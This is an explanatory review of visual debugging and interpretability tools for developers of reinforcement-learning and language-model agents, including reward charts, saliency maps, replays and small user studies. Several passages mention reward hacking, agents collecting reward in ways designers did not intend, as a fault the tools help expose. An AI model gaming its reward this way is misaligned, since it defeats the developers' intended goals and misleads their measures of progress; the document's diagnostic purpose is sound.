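# Visual interpretability tools for non-expert developers of learned agents, and whether they improve tuning

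## What developers tune in a learned agent, and how success is measured

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action, and people judge it by the results. In a learned agent, training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule for choosing actions. Much of the work of building these agents now falls to people without deep training in machine learning, including software engineers, game designers and specialists in the field where the agent will operate. They spend much of their time tuning, which means changing an agent's rewards, settings, feedback, prompts or tools to improve its behavior.

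A learned rule is hard to inspect directly because it may consist of millions of numbers. Researchers have therefore built interactive tools that present an agent's behaviour as a visual summary. This is a chart, map, highlighted image or selection of clips that represents far more behaviour than anyone could watch. Whether these tools lead to better agents depends on what a developer can change and on what a study measured.

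### A small agent and its parts

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) gave student programmers a simple example, a simulated soccer game on an 8 by 8 grid between a learning agent and a player that follows a hand-written routine. On each turn, a player moves one cell in any of four directions or stays put. If the player with the ball tries to enter the other's cell, the ball changes hands. The game ends when a player carries the ball into the opponent's goal, which earns the scorer 1 point and the other player −1.

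Five values describe any situation in this game: the two coordinates of each player, and who has the ball. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is the record of one run: situations, actions and results in order. The *reward function* is the formula that scores the agent's behaviour during training, here 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 for everything else. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

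G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Rosenfeld and colleagues set it to 0.9. A goal on the first move then adds 1 to the return, and a goal on the tenth adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so earlier goals count for more.

The learning method, called Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry for each pairing of situation and action, about 41,000 in all. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. After every move the program corrects one entry:

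Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward r just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′) and the old table entry. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the entry. Suppose α is 0.1 and all entries start at zero. The first goal raises the entry for the final step to 0.1. When the agent next reaches that spot from one cell further back, the entry for the earlier step rises by only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009. Value spreads slowly from the goal to earlier steps, which is why plain reinforcement learning needs so many games.

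Both α and γ are *hyperparameters*, training settings that the developer chooses and the agent does not learn. A developer can also speed up learning with *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress, such as moving towards the goal while holding the ball. Careless shaping teaches unwanted habits. One safe form gives each situation a score and rewards only changes in that score, so a player gains nothing by stepping forward and back. This form provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

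The reward function needs particular care because small edits to it can reverse an agent's behaviour. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the video game Ms. Pacman with one learning algorithm and four reward functions. An agent that earned 0.5 for every time step it stayed alive learned to keep away from ghosts. Another agent, whose reward differed only in sign, lost 0.5 per step and so had an incentive to die as fast as possible.

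### When the agent is built around a language model

A language-model agent uses a language model to plan and to call tools such as a search engine or a database. Its developer usually doesn't train the model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real or pilot use, and 14 had done no model training. Among 53 survey respondents with deployed agents, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, with or without a language model's help, and 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically.

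The developer therefore adjusts prompts, tools and workflow instead of the reward function and learning rate. The workflow is the order of steps around the model. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts workflows that follow predefined code paths with agents that direct their own steps. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, 16 of the 20 teams kept to structured workflows. Some developers build theirs in low-code products such as n8n. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that the behaviour of these workflows depends on their structure, configuration and available tools as well as on the model.

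Developers of LLM-based agents still use trajectories, but usually call them traces. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of Anthropic's Claude Research complained that it missed readily available information. The team could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until it began recording traces in production.

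Such a system, though, has no equivalent of the return unless somebody builds one. Pan and colleagues asked 31 respondents about evaluation, and 74% relied on people checking outputs. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. When such an agent misbehaves, the failure can lie in the model, the surrounding code, a tool or some combination, so there may be no single faulty line to repair. One interviewee could run the same model and set-up twice and get different scores. Builders also described agents that got better or worse because the provider had updated the model, even though the builders had changed nothing.

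### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert developer is someone who builds or adjusts an agent without deep training in machine learning. These developers have quite different gaps in their knowledge.

Someone who cannot program, such as a game designer, may know exactly how a character should move but be unable to write that as a formula. A software engineer new to machine learning can write the formula, but is used to bugs in a particular line of code and programs that behave the same way every time. A machine-learning developer new to reinforcement learning is familiar with learning rates and noisy results, but not with an agent whose actions shape the data it learns from and whose reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (2023) starts from the expectation that these developers meet difficulties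 that other machine-learning work does not prepare them for.

Published studies apply the label "non-expert" loosely. The 48 non-experts in Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments were computer science students specialising in AI, and the 16 who built soccer players had attended about two lectures on reinforcement learning. They belong with the machine-learning developers new to the method, and Rosenfeld and colleagues explicitly left designers who cannot program to later work. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) reports that the 21 participants in its first study rated their own familiarity with reinforcement learning at an average of 2.48 out of 5, which does not show whether they could code. Towers and colleagues recruited 100 paid members of the public, who did not need to be developers. A finding about one of these populations may not hold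 for the others.

### Four results that a study can report

| Result | What researchers record | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The person's opinion of the tool | Ratings of ease, usefulness or confidence |
| Understanding | Whether the person's picture of the agent is correct | Share of right answers about its next action or its goal |
| Decision | What the person chooses after using the tool | Quality of the chosen reward function, setting, prompt or agent |
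| Tuning outcome | How the resulting agent performs | Win rate, return or task success in fresh runs |

The evidence gives little support for the idea that success on one measure in the table leads to success on the next, so a tool that people like may not help them understand the agent or make it better.

People's ratings of an explanation can fail to show how well it helps them understand an agent. Towers and colleagues showed people explanations of a Ms. Pacman agent's behaviour and asked them to pick its goal from the four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with video clips of similar moments from the agent's training, but only 28.7% of the time with a sentence describing its next action. Yet they rated the two almost equally for helping them understand, averaging 3.56 out of 5 for the clips and 3.50 for the sentence.

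A developer can understand what an agent is doing and still not know which setting to change. Suppose a developer correctly sees that the soccer agent hangs back in its own half. The agent may have played too few games, its discount factor may be so low that a distant goal barely affects its choices, or a shaping reward may reward defence too much. Each of these calls for a different change. A developer can also tune an agent without understanding it, by trying ten settings and keeping the best.

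A developer's sensible decision can still produce a bad agent. In a second experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues had 16 students work on Pursuit, a game in which two predators chase prey across a grid, and 16 others on the video game Mario. Most of the Pursuit group rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey, and 15 of the 16 agents with shaped rewards beat a plain learner. The same idea works poorly in Mario, where rewarding movement to the right, towards the princess, ignores the enemies and gaps in the way. In that game, 11 of the 16 agents with shaped rewards failed to beat the plain learner on any measure. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that the 45-minute limit explained the poor results, and a test run in Mario did take up to half a minute, compared with seconds in the earlier games.

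In the same experiment, participants' ratings of the methods were a poor guide to tuning outcomes in both games. Participants tried two further techniques: abstraction, which merges situations that the programmer considers equivalent, and similarity functions, which let an experience in one situation also update others that the programmer considers similar. In Pursuit, they rated similarity functions the least appropriate method (5.7 out of 10, against 7.3 for abstraction), but 14 of 16 similarity agents beat the plain learner during training, compared with only 4 of 16 abstraction agents. In Mario, they rated similarity functions the most appropriate (8.3). The similarity agents led briefly at the start of training, but 13 of the 16 failed, more than with either other method.

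### The case for objective measures

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that this sort of discrepancy is a general problem in their field. Researchers who explain agents' behaviour often don't test their explanations on people, and those who do tend to collect ratings of confidence or comprehension. These ratings are opinions, and they vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it. Researchers then declare an explanation successful without having tested it for its stated purpose on its stated audience. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure *actionability*, which they define as the ability of an explanation to affect or change human behaviour.

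Several tests have been proposed for debugging. In one, people predict the agent's next action, which is easy to score but reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. In another, they identify the agent's overall goal, as in the Ms. Pacman study, but this requires training a separate agent for every candidate goal. People can also be asked to name the agent's next sub-goal, although there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, or to say what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently. Answering time can be recorded in any of these tests, but it is very noisy.

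Gyevnar and Towers support keeping ratings. How people feel about an explanation affects whether they will adopt it, and comparing ratings with test scores shows whether confidence tracks accuracy. When it doesn't, people may become confident in false beliefs and be worse off than with no explanation, a danger discussed later as over-trust. They therefore recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation.

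The argument against relying on ratings alone is convincing, and the Ms. Pacman results support it. But the debugging tests measure only understanding, and none of them includes repairing an agent and measuring the repaired version. The definition of actionability also doesn't distinguish good changes in behaviour from bad ones, so an explanation that leads a developer to choose a worse reward function would still count as actionable.

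Researchers define "objective" evaluation differently. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *XRL-Bench* (2024), "objective" means measured without people, and any human response counts as subjective. A quiz score is therefore subjective in those two works, although Gyevnar and Towers consider it objective. *XRL-Bench* also cautions that relying too heavily on human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive.

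### Reading a small study

A *control group* does the same task without the tool under test. In a *between-subjects* design, each person works under only one condition, so differences in skill between the groups can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. In a *within-subjects* design, each person works under every condition, which cancels out differences in individual skill but lets practice carry over from one session to the next. Researchers counter this carryover by varying the order of the conditions.

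In Rosenfeld and colleagues' within-subjects soccer experiment, sixteen graduate students each built one agent with abstraction and another with a similarity function, a week apart and in varied order. During training, the similarity agents won 68.2% of their games on average and the abstraction agents won 42.7%. The plain learner, which used neither technique, won 60.8%. This baseline shows that abstraction lowered the win rate on average, which comparing the two techniques alone would not have revealed.

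After each session the students filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire in which people rate their perceived workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It is a measure of liking in a broad sense. A low score means the work felt light, but the agent may still be poor.

The difference in workload scores between the two techniques had a *p-value* of 0.23. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this difference was not significant, but that does not show that the workloads were equal. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote that they would need many more participants to determine whether the workloads differed.

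A study of a dozen people can settle little. If 12 developers each work with and without a tool, and the researcher counts how many do better with it, at least 10 must do so for the result to reach significance (p = 0.04); with nine, p = 0.15. If the tool helps three developers in four, a study of this size will still miss the effect about six times in ten. Small studies can also suggest differences that don't exist. When 20 questionnaire items are compared at the 0.05 level and there are no real differences, one item on average will still appear significant.

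Small studies can still detect large, consistent effects. All 16 students built a better soccer player with a similarity function than with abstraction. If the two techniques were equally good, all 16 results would favor the same one in about one in 33,000 such experiments.

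## What the tools show and what they let a developer change

During training, developers usually watch the total reward per run first, but it can rise while the agent's behaviour is wrong. The independent game developer gzrjzcx (2020) described such a case on the Unity game engine's forum, in *How to debug reward design in RL training?* The agent had to stack blocks in a column. Total reward had settled at the level the developer wanted and the other training metrics looked good, but in the game the agent dropped blocks at random. After a slow search, gzrjzcx found that the code calculated some rewards incorrectly. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) gives much the same reason for building a visual tool: reward can seem to increase while the agent's performance gets worse.

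The post does not identify the faulty rewards, but a simple version of the bug could be code that should give 1 point when a block lands on the column but gives it wherever the block lands. Early in training, the agent wastes most of its moves and drops few blocks. Later it drops all 20 and earns 20 points, the same total as a perfect stacker. Because the reward is the same wherever a block lands, the agent has no reason to learn to stack. The common displays differ considerably in how much of this fault they would show.

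### Charts of reward and actions

To draw a training curve, a tool adds up the rewards in each run and plots the totals in order, often after averaging neighbouring runs to smooth the line. The curve shows whether the agent is earning more under the reward function as coded, but not whether that function matches what the developer wants. In the block game, the curve climbs to 20 and stays there.

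RLInspect also measures volatility, the standard deviation of the rewards. Kalra and colleagues treat high volatility as a sign of unstable training. An agent that earns exactly 20 points in every run has a volatility of zero, so this measure would make the faulty agent look even better. The tool also discards outliers before averaging the rewards, which makes the averages steadier but may remove the unusual runs a developer most needs to see.

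A second kind of chart splits the reward into its components. Many reward functions are weighted sums of several terms, and *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes a tool called Vizarel that can plot each term separately. Deshpande's master's thesis, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward combines speed, collision penalties and distance from an ideal path. Suppose the car earns 1 point for each second at full speed and loses 5 for each collision. A reckless minute with four collisions scores 60 − 20 = 40, while a slow and careful minute might score 30. The reckless minute has the higher total, and only the separate collision line, at −20, shows that the agent is accepting collisions in exchange for speed.

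The component chart therefore shows which term the agent's reward comes from. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that it could help developers prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend. The chart works only if the code records each term separately, and it does not check that a term measures what its label describes. In the block game, the line labelled "block on column" would show a perfect 20. Splitting the reward exposes badly chosen weights, but a term that the code calculates wrongly looks correct until someone compares it with what happened in the game.

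Action distributions count how often the agent picks each action, regardless of reward. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a tool for agents that defend a simulated computer network against an attacker. The tool draws a pie chart of the defender's actions in one run and a plot of those actions in order. The pie chart can reveal an agent that has come to use only one action, and the sequence plot can reveal a loop. Neither shows the situation in which the agent acted, so a developer can't tell from them whether a defender that keeps repeating one action is stuck or is responding sensibly to a persistent attack. For the block game, a chart of landing places would show drops spread evenly across the floor, which is a clear symptom but does not identify the cause.

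RLInspect condenses the distribution into one number, which it calls action confidence:

confidence(s) = 1 − entropy(π(s)), where entropy(π(s)) = −Σ p(a|s) logₖ p(a|s)

Here p(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and k is the number of actions. With two actions, the confidence is 0 when the probabilities are 50% each and 0.53 when they are 90% and 10%. The tool averages the confidence over the same set of situations throughout training, and Kalra and colleagues argue that this average should approach 1 as a well-behaved agent learns.

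For agents that learn Q-values, RLInspect's confidence score depends on the scale of the rewards. The tool first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.9, their probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%, and confidence is close to 0, even for a fully trained agent that always takes the better action. If every reward were multiplied by 100, the same agent would behave identically but have a confidence of 0.999. A developer can therefore compare scores within one training run but not between agents with different reward functions, and a high score does not mean that the action is right.

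### Maps, highlights and replays

A situation, or state, may consist of dozens of numbers or a whole screen of pixels. A two-dimensional state map reduces each state to a single point and places similar states close together. RLInspect does this with principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which the states vary most. The map shows where the agent has been and which regions it has missed. Kalra and colleagues studied an agent on Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They plotted its exploratory moves beside the moves that followed its learned policy, and concluded that the agent had explored too little.

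Vizarel maps the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience that some agents learn from repeatedly. Points with a larger learning error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning formula, appear larger. The user can circle a cluster to see a histogram of its actions or rewards. In the block game, a developer who circled a cluster of screens with scattered blocks would find it full of 1-point rewards, which would bring them close to the bug. But they would have to suspect that cluster first. The axes of such a map also have no plain meaning, and neighboring states may differ in the detail that matters.

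A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the network. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019), an early example of a tool that uses such maps, examines deep Q-networks, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Its demonstration agent plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. DQNViz uses guided back-propagation, which traces a response in the network back to the pixels that strengthened it. The resulting map shows what on the screen the network responds to, but not whether that response is useful, and a highlighted region may not have driven the choice of action. In the block game, the highlights might cover the falling block and miss the column. An agent with a correct reward function but too little training could produce the same map.

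*Understanding RL Vision* shows how researchers can check their interpretation of what an agent responds to. After analysing an agent for the game CoinRun, the researchers edited the network's weights by hand to blind it to certain hazards, then checked which hazards made the edited agent fail. This is far stronger evidence than a plausible highlighted image region, but few non-expert developers could edit the weights this way.

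Replay is the most direct display. The tool plays back a stored trajectory to show what the agent did, but long recordings are hard to review. DQNViz covers stretches of 25,000 game steps, so Wang and colleagues wrote each action as a digit (0 for staying still, 2 for right, 3 for left) and let users search the resulting string with regular expressions, which programmers use to find patterns in text. The pattern (20\*30\*){5,} finds every place where the paddle went right and then left, with or without pauses, at least five times in a row. The user can then watch the matching video. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other tools that choose short clips automatically, and one called PolicyExplainer that answers "why" and "why not" questions about an action.

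For any step in a replay, CybORGView draws two diagrams of the network, one of the state the defender perceives and one of the true state. If an infected machine is missing from the first diagram, the defender lacked the information it needed. If the machine appears there and the defender ignored it, the developer should look at the policy or the reward used to train it.

A replay that displays the reward at each step would be enough to diagnose the problem in the block game, because the developer would see a block land beside the column and the score rise by 1. gzrjzcx improvised a version of this by logging every event that could earn a large reward, watching video for odd behaviour and then looking up the events behind it. Developers can still miss a rare fault if it occurs in a run they don't watch. Charts and maps help them choose which run to open, and Vizarel links them to replay by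 displaying the game image for whichever point the user hovers over.

### Word-by-word displays for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models. In one common method, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the wording of the better answers more likely. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for inspecting GRPO and four related methods. The tool first shows a circular chart of the whole training run, with one ring each for measures such as reward and response length. When the user picks a step, it shows that step's answers and colours each token (a word or piece of a word) green if the next update will make it more likely and pink if less likely. Clicking a token opens the training formula with that token's numbers filled in.

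The worked example comes from a small Llama model trained on mathematics problems for 1,249 steps. At step 242, one prompt asked for the larger of two numbers with a difference of 3 and a sum of 31. Every answer was 17, which is correct, and received the full reward of 1.00. The tokens were still white because every answer had an *advantage* of 0. GRPO calculates the advantage by comparing each answer's reward with the average for its group, so when all the rewards are 1, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If one answer in four had been wrong, the average would have been 0.75. The correct answers would have been 0.25 above it and the wrong one 0.75 below, so training would have favored the correct answers.

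The arithmetic is the same as in the block game. A scoring program that accepts every answer, right or wrong, produces a perfect reward curve but no learning, and UNIPO would show the wrong answers in white. If the program accepted only some of the wrong answers, UNIPO would show those in green wherever other answers in their group scored lower. A developer who can tell right answers from wrong ones could spot either pattern without following the mathematics.

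### What a developer can change

A display can help a developer find a fault, but correcting it requires some control over the agent or its training. The simplest controls are sliders and form fields. *MyoInteract* (2026) uses them to set up reinforcement-learning tasks for simulated users, which are virtual bodies that learn to operate an interface. One of the 12 participants in its workshop liked adjusting values without typing or remembering commands. But sliders change only the settings that the tool's makers chose to expose. The mistake in the block game is in the code that calculates the reward, so a slider would not fix it.

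Editing the reward function has wider effects and takes more work. The developer must retrain the agent, because its policy was learned from the old formula, and can no longer compare old reward totals with new ones. If the collision penalty for the car rises from 5 to 10 points, the total for the reckless minute, which includes four collisions, falls from 40 points to 20 even though the driving is the same. To compare versions, the developer needs a measure whose definition stays the same, such as collisions per minute. *ReLVis* (2019) addresses the related problem of comparing hyperparameters. It links their values to the outcomes and behaviour of the resulting agents.

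What-if states change the agent's situation without changing the agent. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the real state but leads the policy to choose another action. The method in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) starts from a failed run and asks a person to demonstrate the behaviour they wanted. A program then changes features of the starting scene, such as an object's colour, reruns the same policy and looks for the smallest change that brings the agent's actions close to the demonstration. If recolouring one object is enough, the agent has probably learned to depend on colour. In the block game, the developer could move the column and see whether the drops followed it.

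User tests of such methods have given mixed results. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports that what-if states helped people identify what in the environment had caused a failure. But participants in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) picked the right behaviour only slightly more often than chance.

A replay repeats a recorded run. The control panel in *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020), for example, retrieves any logged run and any frame within it. A rerun goes further by restoring the simulator to an earlier moment, changing something and continuing from there. Some debuggers for language-model agents offer the same with an edited prompt. A better result after a rerun may be luck unless the simulator also restores its random numbers or the developer repeats the rerun many times. Forcing a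 different action in one run does not change the policy, so the agent will make the same choice next time unless the developer changes its training.

Most of the tools built for inspection offer few of these controls.

| Tool | What the user can change in it | Evaluation its makers report |
|---|---|---|
| DQNViz | Search patterns and views | New rule for random moves, ten runs per setting |
| Vizarel | Views and selected data | Walkthrough and early opinion survey |
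| RLInspect | Choice of analyses | One Cartpole example |
| CybORGView | Number and length of runs, batch size, choice of two algorithms | None |
| UNIPO | Step, token and methods on display | Two hypothetical scenarios |

### What the makers' own examples can establish

Most of the evidence in the table consists of system descriptions and usage scenarios written by the people who built the systems. A good scenario shows that a certain fault is visible in the tool and that someone can trace it to its cause, but not that other people would find the fault or tune better agents. The builders choose a fault that suits the tool, know which view to open, and have no reason to report the false leads a newcomer would follow.

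The scenarios also vary in how much of the process they cover, from diagnosing a problem to retraining the agent. Cho and colleagues call their scenarios hypothetical. The professor and researcher are invented, but the numbers at step 242 come from a real training run. Vizarel's walkthrough uses HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In it, Deshpande and colleagues take widely varying learning errors as a sign that the agent overestimates its future reward. They name algorithms known to reduce that problem, but they don't report retraining the agent.

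RLInspect's example raises doubts even about the diagnosis. The Cartpole agent's confidence fell from about episode 650 (an episode is one run), and Kalra and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to vanishing gradients, where the signal that adjusts the network shrinks to almost nothing. But they report that the gradients vanished in episodes 666 to 672, after the decline had begun, so something else may have started it. The rewards also became more volatile during the decline, which gave a developer watching them some warning, so the example doesn't show the fault that motivated the tool.

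Deshpande asked reinforcement-learning users to rate from 0 to 10 whether they thought Vizarel would help them find bugs (7.5 on average), identify improvements (7.0) and tell whether an algorithm was working as intended (8.0). He described these results as preliminary and did not give the number of respondents. Because the ratings are predictions of usefulness, they are evidence about whether users like the tool rather than whether it helps them. He left a comparison with existing debugging tools to future work.

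DQNViz comes closest to reporting a tuning outcome. Its Breakout agent made 5% of its moves at random to explore. Wang and colleagues saw in the displays that some of these moves interrupted a deliberate one and lost a life, while others helped by breaking the agent out of a repetitive loop. They wrote a rule that used pattern detection to time the random moves. Over ten runs of 25,000 steps, the total reward averaged 4,899 with the new rule and 4,199 with the 5% rate, an improvement of 17%. An agent with a 2% rate made about as many random moves as the new rule did (492 against 503) but averaged only 3,781, which suggests that the timing of the moves mattered as well as their number.

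So a visual finding led to a better agent at least once. However, the people who made the finding had also built the tool, and their presentation gives averages without the spread between runs. Saldanha and colleagues (2019) point out in *ReLVis* that DQNViz suits only one environment with a small set of actions, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classes DQNViz as an interface designed for experts.

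*MARLens* (2024) reports a trial of a tool for agents that control traffic lights. The participants were 10 traffic-engineering students from outside the project who already knew the basics of reinforcement learning. They watched a 20-minute demonstration, worked through three tasks, one of which was to describe how training had gone, and filled in a questionnaire. This is better evidence of usability than a scenario, but the students' praise for the display and their descriptions of training don't show that the tool helps anyone repair an agent.

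Tholl and colleagues make the strongest claim for non-experts, writing that developers can easily tune agents through CybORGView's interface and that it lowers the technical expertise required. They do not report testing it with participants, comparing it with other tools or improving an agent by using it. The interface does let developers start a training run and extract its records without writing code, which may help a network-security specialist.

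But the interface is simple partly because it removes choices. The learning rate and the limit on how far the policy can move in one update are fixed because, as Tholl and colleagues explain, poor values easily damage training. This is a reasonable precaution for beginners, but it prevents them from correcting those settings when they are the problem. Users also cannot split or edit the reward in the interface, so a developer who found a fault behind a rising reward would have to go back to the code. The user still has to decide how many runs are enough, and whether a pie chart dominated by one action indicates a collapsed policy or a sound defence.

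A simple study could test the claim. Security specialists with no training in reinforcement learning could each receive the same faulty defender, half with CybORGView and half with ordinary logs and scripts. The researchers would then measure how well the retrained defenders handled new attacks.

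## Interviews, surveys and workshops with developers

Judging whether a tool suits non-experts requires knowing what they find hard. Researchers have asked developers about this mostly in the games industry, where designers often depend on engineers to build a character's behaviour.

*Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) gives the most detailed account, based on interviews with 17 people who create game agents: seven at large studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The lab participants used machine learning to build demonstrations inside commercial games. The studio participants mostly wrote behaviour by hand, for example as behaviour trees, which pick a character's next action by working through branching rules. Fifteen of the 17 were engineers, and only one participant was a designer working with reinforcement learning.

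Interviews of this kind can show what obstacles developers face, how they describe them and what help they want. But nobody tunes an agent during an interview, so the interviews can't show whether that help would lead to better agents. Developers may also be wrong about what would help. The students working on Pursuit, for example, gave their lowest rating to a technique that worked well for most of them.

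### Waiting for training

The reinforcement-learning engineers in the interviews all mentioned how many steps of play an agent needs before it shows even early results. They could not simply speed up the games, because computing power was limited and the simulated physics broke down at higher speeds. One engineer's set-up collected five steps a second, or a million in 2.3 days, and the engineer expected to wait a couple of weeks for the agent to learn anything. The designer who worked with reinforcement learning could run only one experiment at a time, each lasting days, and so tried fewer ideas.

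This delay limits how much any display can help. A developer may spot a faulty reward in a replay within a minute, but must then retrain the agent to find out whether the fix worked.

Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set a practical target of letting a developer start training at the end of the working day and have a new agent the next morning. The target comes from their work at Electronic Arts on the goalkeeper in *EA SPORTS FC 25*, so it reflects one team's experience. Training the goalkeeper took two to four days at first. They cut this to about 12 hours, partly by reusing recorded data and having the agent practise selected scenarios. They could correct a specific fault in two to four hours, but repeated corrections raise the risk that the agent forgets what it learned earlier. Playtesters found the new goalkeeper more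 believable than the hand-coded one, and its save ratio was 10% higher. Machine-learning specialists did this tuning, rather than non-expert developers.

Four years earlier, in *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2022) had tried to shorten the wait by training agents to test game levels without a reward function. They used imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded play. A designer plays through the level, watches the agent try it and takes back the controller to correct mistakes. On one level, the imitation-learning agent trained in just over a minute, compared with 4.5 hours for a reinforcement-learning agent with a hand-tuned reward, and both reached the goal in 95% of attempts. In a large city level, the imitation-learning agent trained in 13 minutes instead of four hours but succeeded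 slightly less often (81% against 86%).

The researchers then surveyed 16 professional game and level designers, 15 of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The designers judged the method from a demonstration and did not train agents themselves. Most thought it would be useful, though one warned that busy level designers would not take the time to record demonstrations.

### Control over style

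Jacob and colleagues interviewed 17 people, seven of whom stressed the designer's control over a character. One studio designer could reorder the blocks in a behaviour tree but had to ask an engineer to write a new block or expose its settings.

In three group sessions and individual interviews for *Design-Driven Requirements for Computationally Co-Creative Game AI Design Tools*, Partlan, Kleinman and colleagues (2021) asked two experienced game AI designers to imagine a better tool, and heard similar concerns. One designer wanted to lock a behaviour once it was right, so that players could learn to predict it. The discussion was about behaviour trees. Locking is harder with a learned agent, because one network may produce all its behaviour, and retraining it to remove one behaviour can change others.

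The survey of 16 designers seems to contradict this. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated exploration beyond the demonstrations as the most important feature (6.81 on average) and controllability as the least (4.18). But they were rating agents that test levels, which players never meet and whose unexpected behaviour can expose a bug. The question also contrasted control with "complete autonomy", so a middling answer could mean that a designer wanted some of each. Of the nine features, controllability had the most varied answers. The averages are consistent with 16 responses, but some of the percentages are not. For instance, 72.2% matches 13 people out of 18 but no whole number of people out of 16.

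Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes a prototype for controlling an agent's style, from a project that Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann advised. The agent had learned to reach a goal behind two walls as fast as possible, but it scraped along the walls. The prototype shows the designer two clips of the agent side by side, and the designer picks the one closer to the desired style, without having to write a formula for natural movement. A second network learns to score style from these choices, and further training adds its score to the original reward. The agent reached the desired behaviour after 50 comparisons.

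Adding the two rewards creates a new tuning problem. With too much weight on style, the agent ran to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal. In the prototype, the designer specifies the worst acceptable performance instead of setting the weight directly. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per second, initially reaches the goal in 11 seconds, and may take up to 15. The weight on style falls from its maximum at 11 seconds to half that at 13 and zero at 15, so training shifts back toward the goal as the agent nears the limit. The designer can set this limit in seconds, which mean something in the game, instead of choosing a ratio between two rewards.

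In the experiments, a looser limit let the agent keep farther from the walls, and the strictest one left its path almost unchanged. But the researchers acted as the designer themselves and measured style by average distance from the walls. They say the approach still needs a user study, and they expect more complex styles to take more comparisons.

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, let the user choose the style after training. Their reward function has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for style:

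reward = task reward + θ₁ × style reward 1 + θ₂ × style reward 2 + …

The weights θ vary between training runs of the game, and the agent receives them as part of its input, so it learns to behave differently for different weights. A user can then change the weights and see the result without retraining. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, a positive weight on saving tyres produces careful driving, and a negative one makes the car drift through corners. Adjusting the weights this way removes the wait that the interviewed designer complained about, but only for styles that someone has already expressed as rewards. A designer who thinks of a new style still needs an engineer and another round of training.

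### Graphs, replays and unfamiliar terms

Three of the reinforcement-learning creators whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed found it hard to predict an agent's behaviour from its training graphs. The designer among them said graphs helped when the reward exactly matched the desired result, but that suspiciously high returns came from reward hacking. An engineer preferred to play against the agent and record its attempts. Their experience agrees with gzrjzcx's forum report about the block-stacking agent.

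More recent requests come from users of ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in the Unity game engine. In the forum thread *Help Shape the Future of ML Agents!*, Unity asked users what to improve. The forum index lists 25 replies, the last in December 2025. The post with the most likes came from a programmer who had spent a month on a shooting-game enemy that still could not aim. The programmer wanted the toolkit to configure training automatically and highlight problematic reward settings. Another user asked for live monitoring beyond TensorBoard, the program that plots ML-Agents' training curves. A third wanted a profiler that would show which observations the agent relied on and which were unnecessary.

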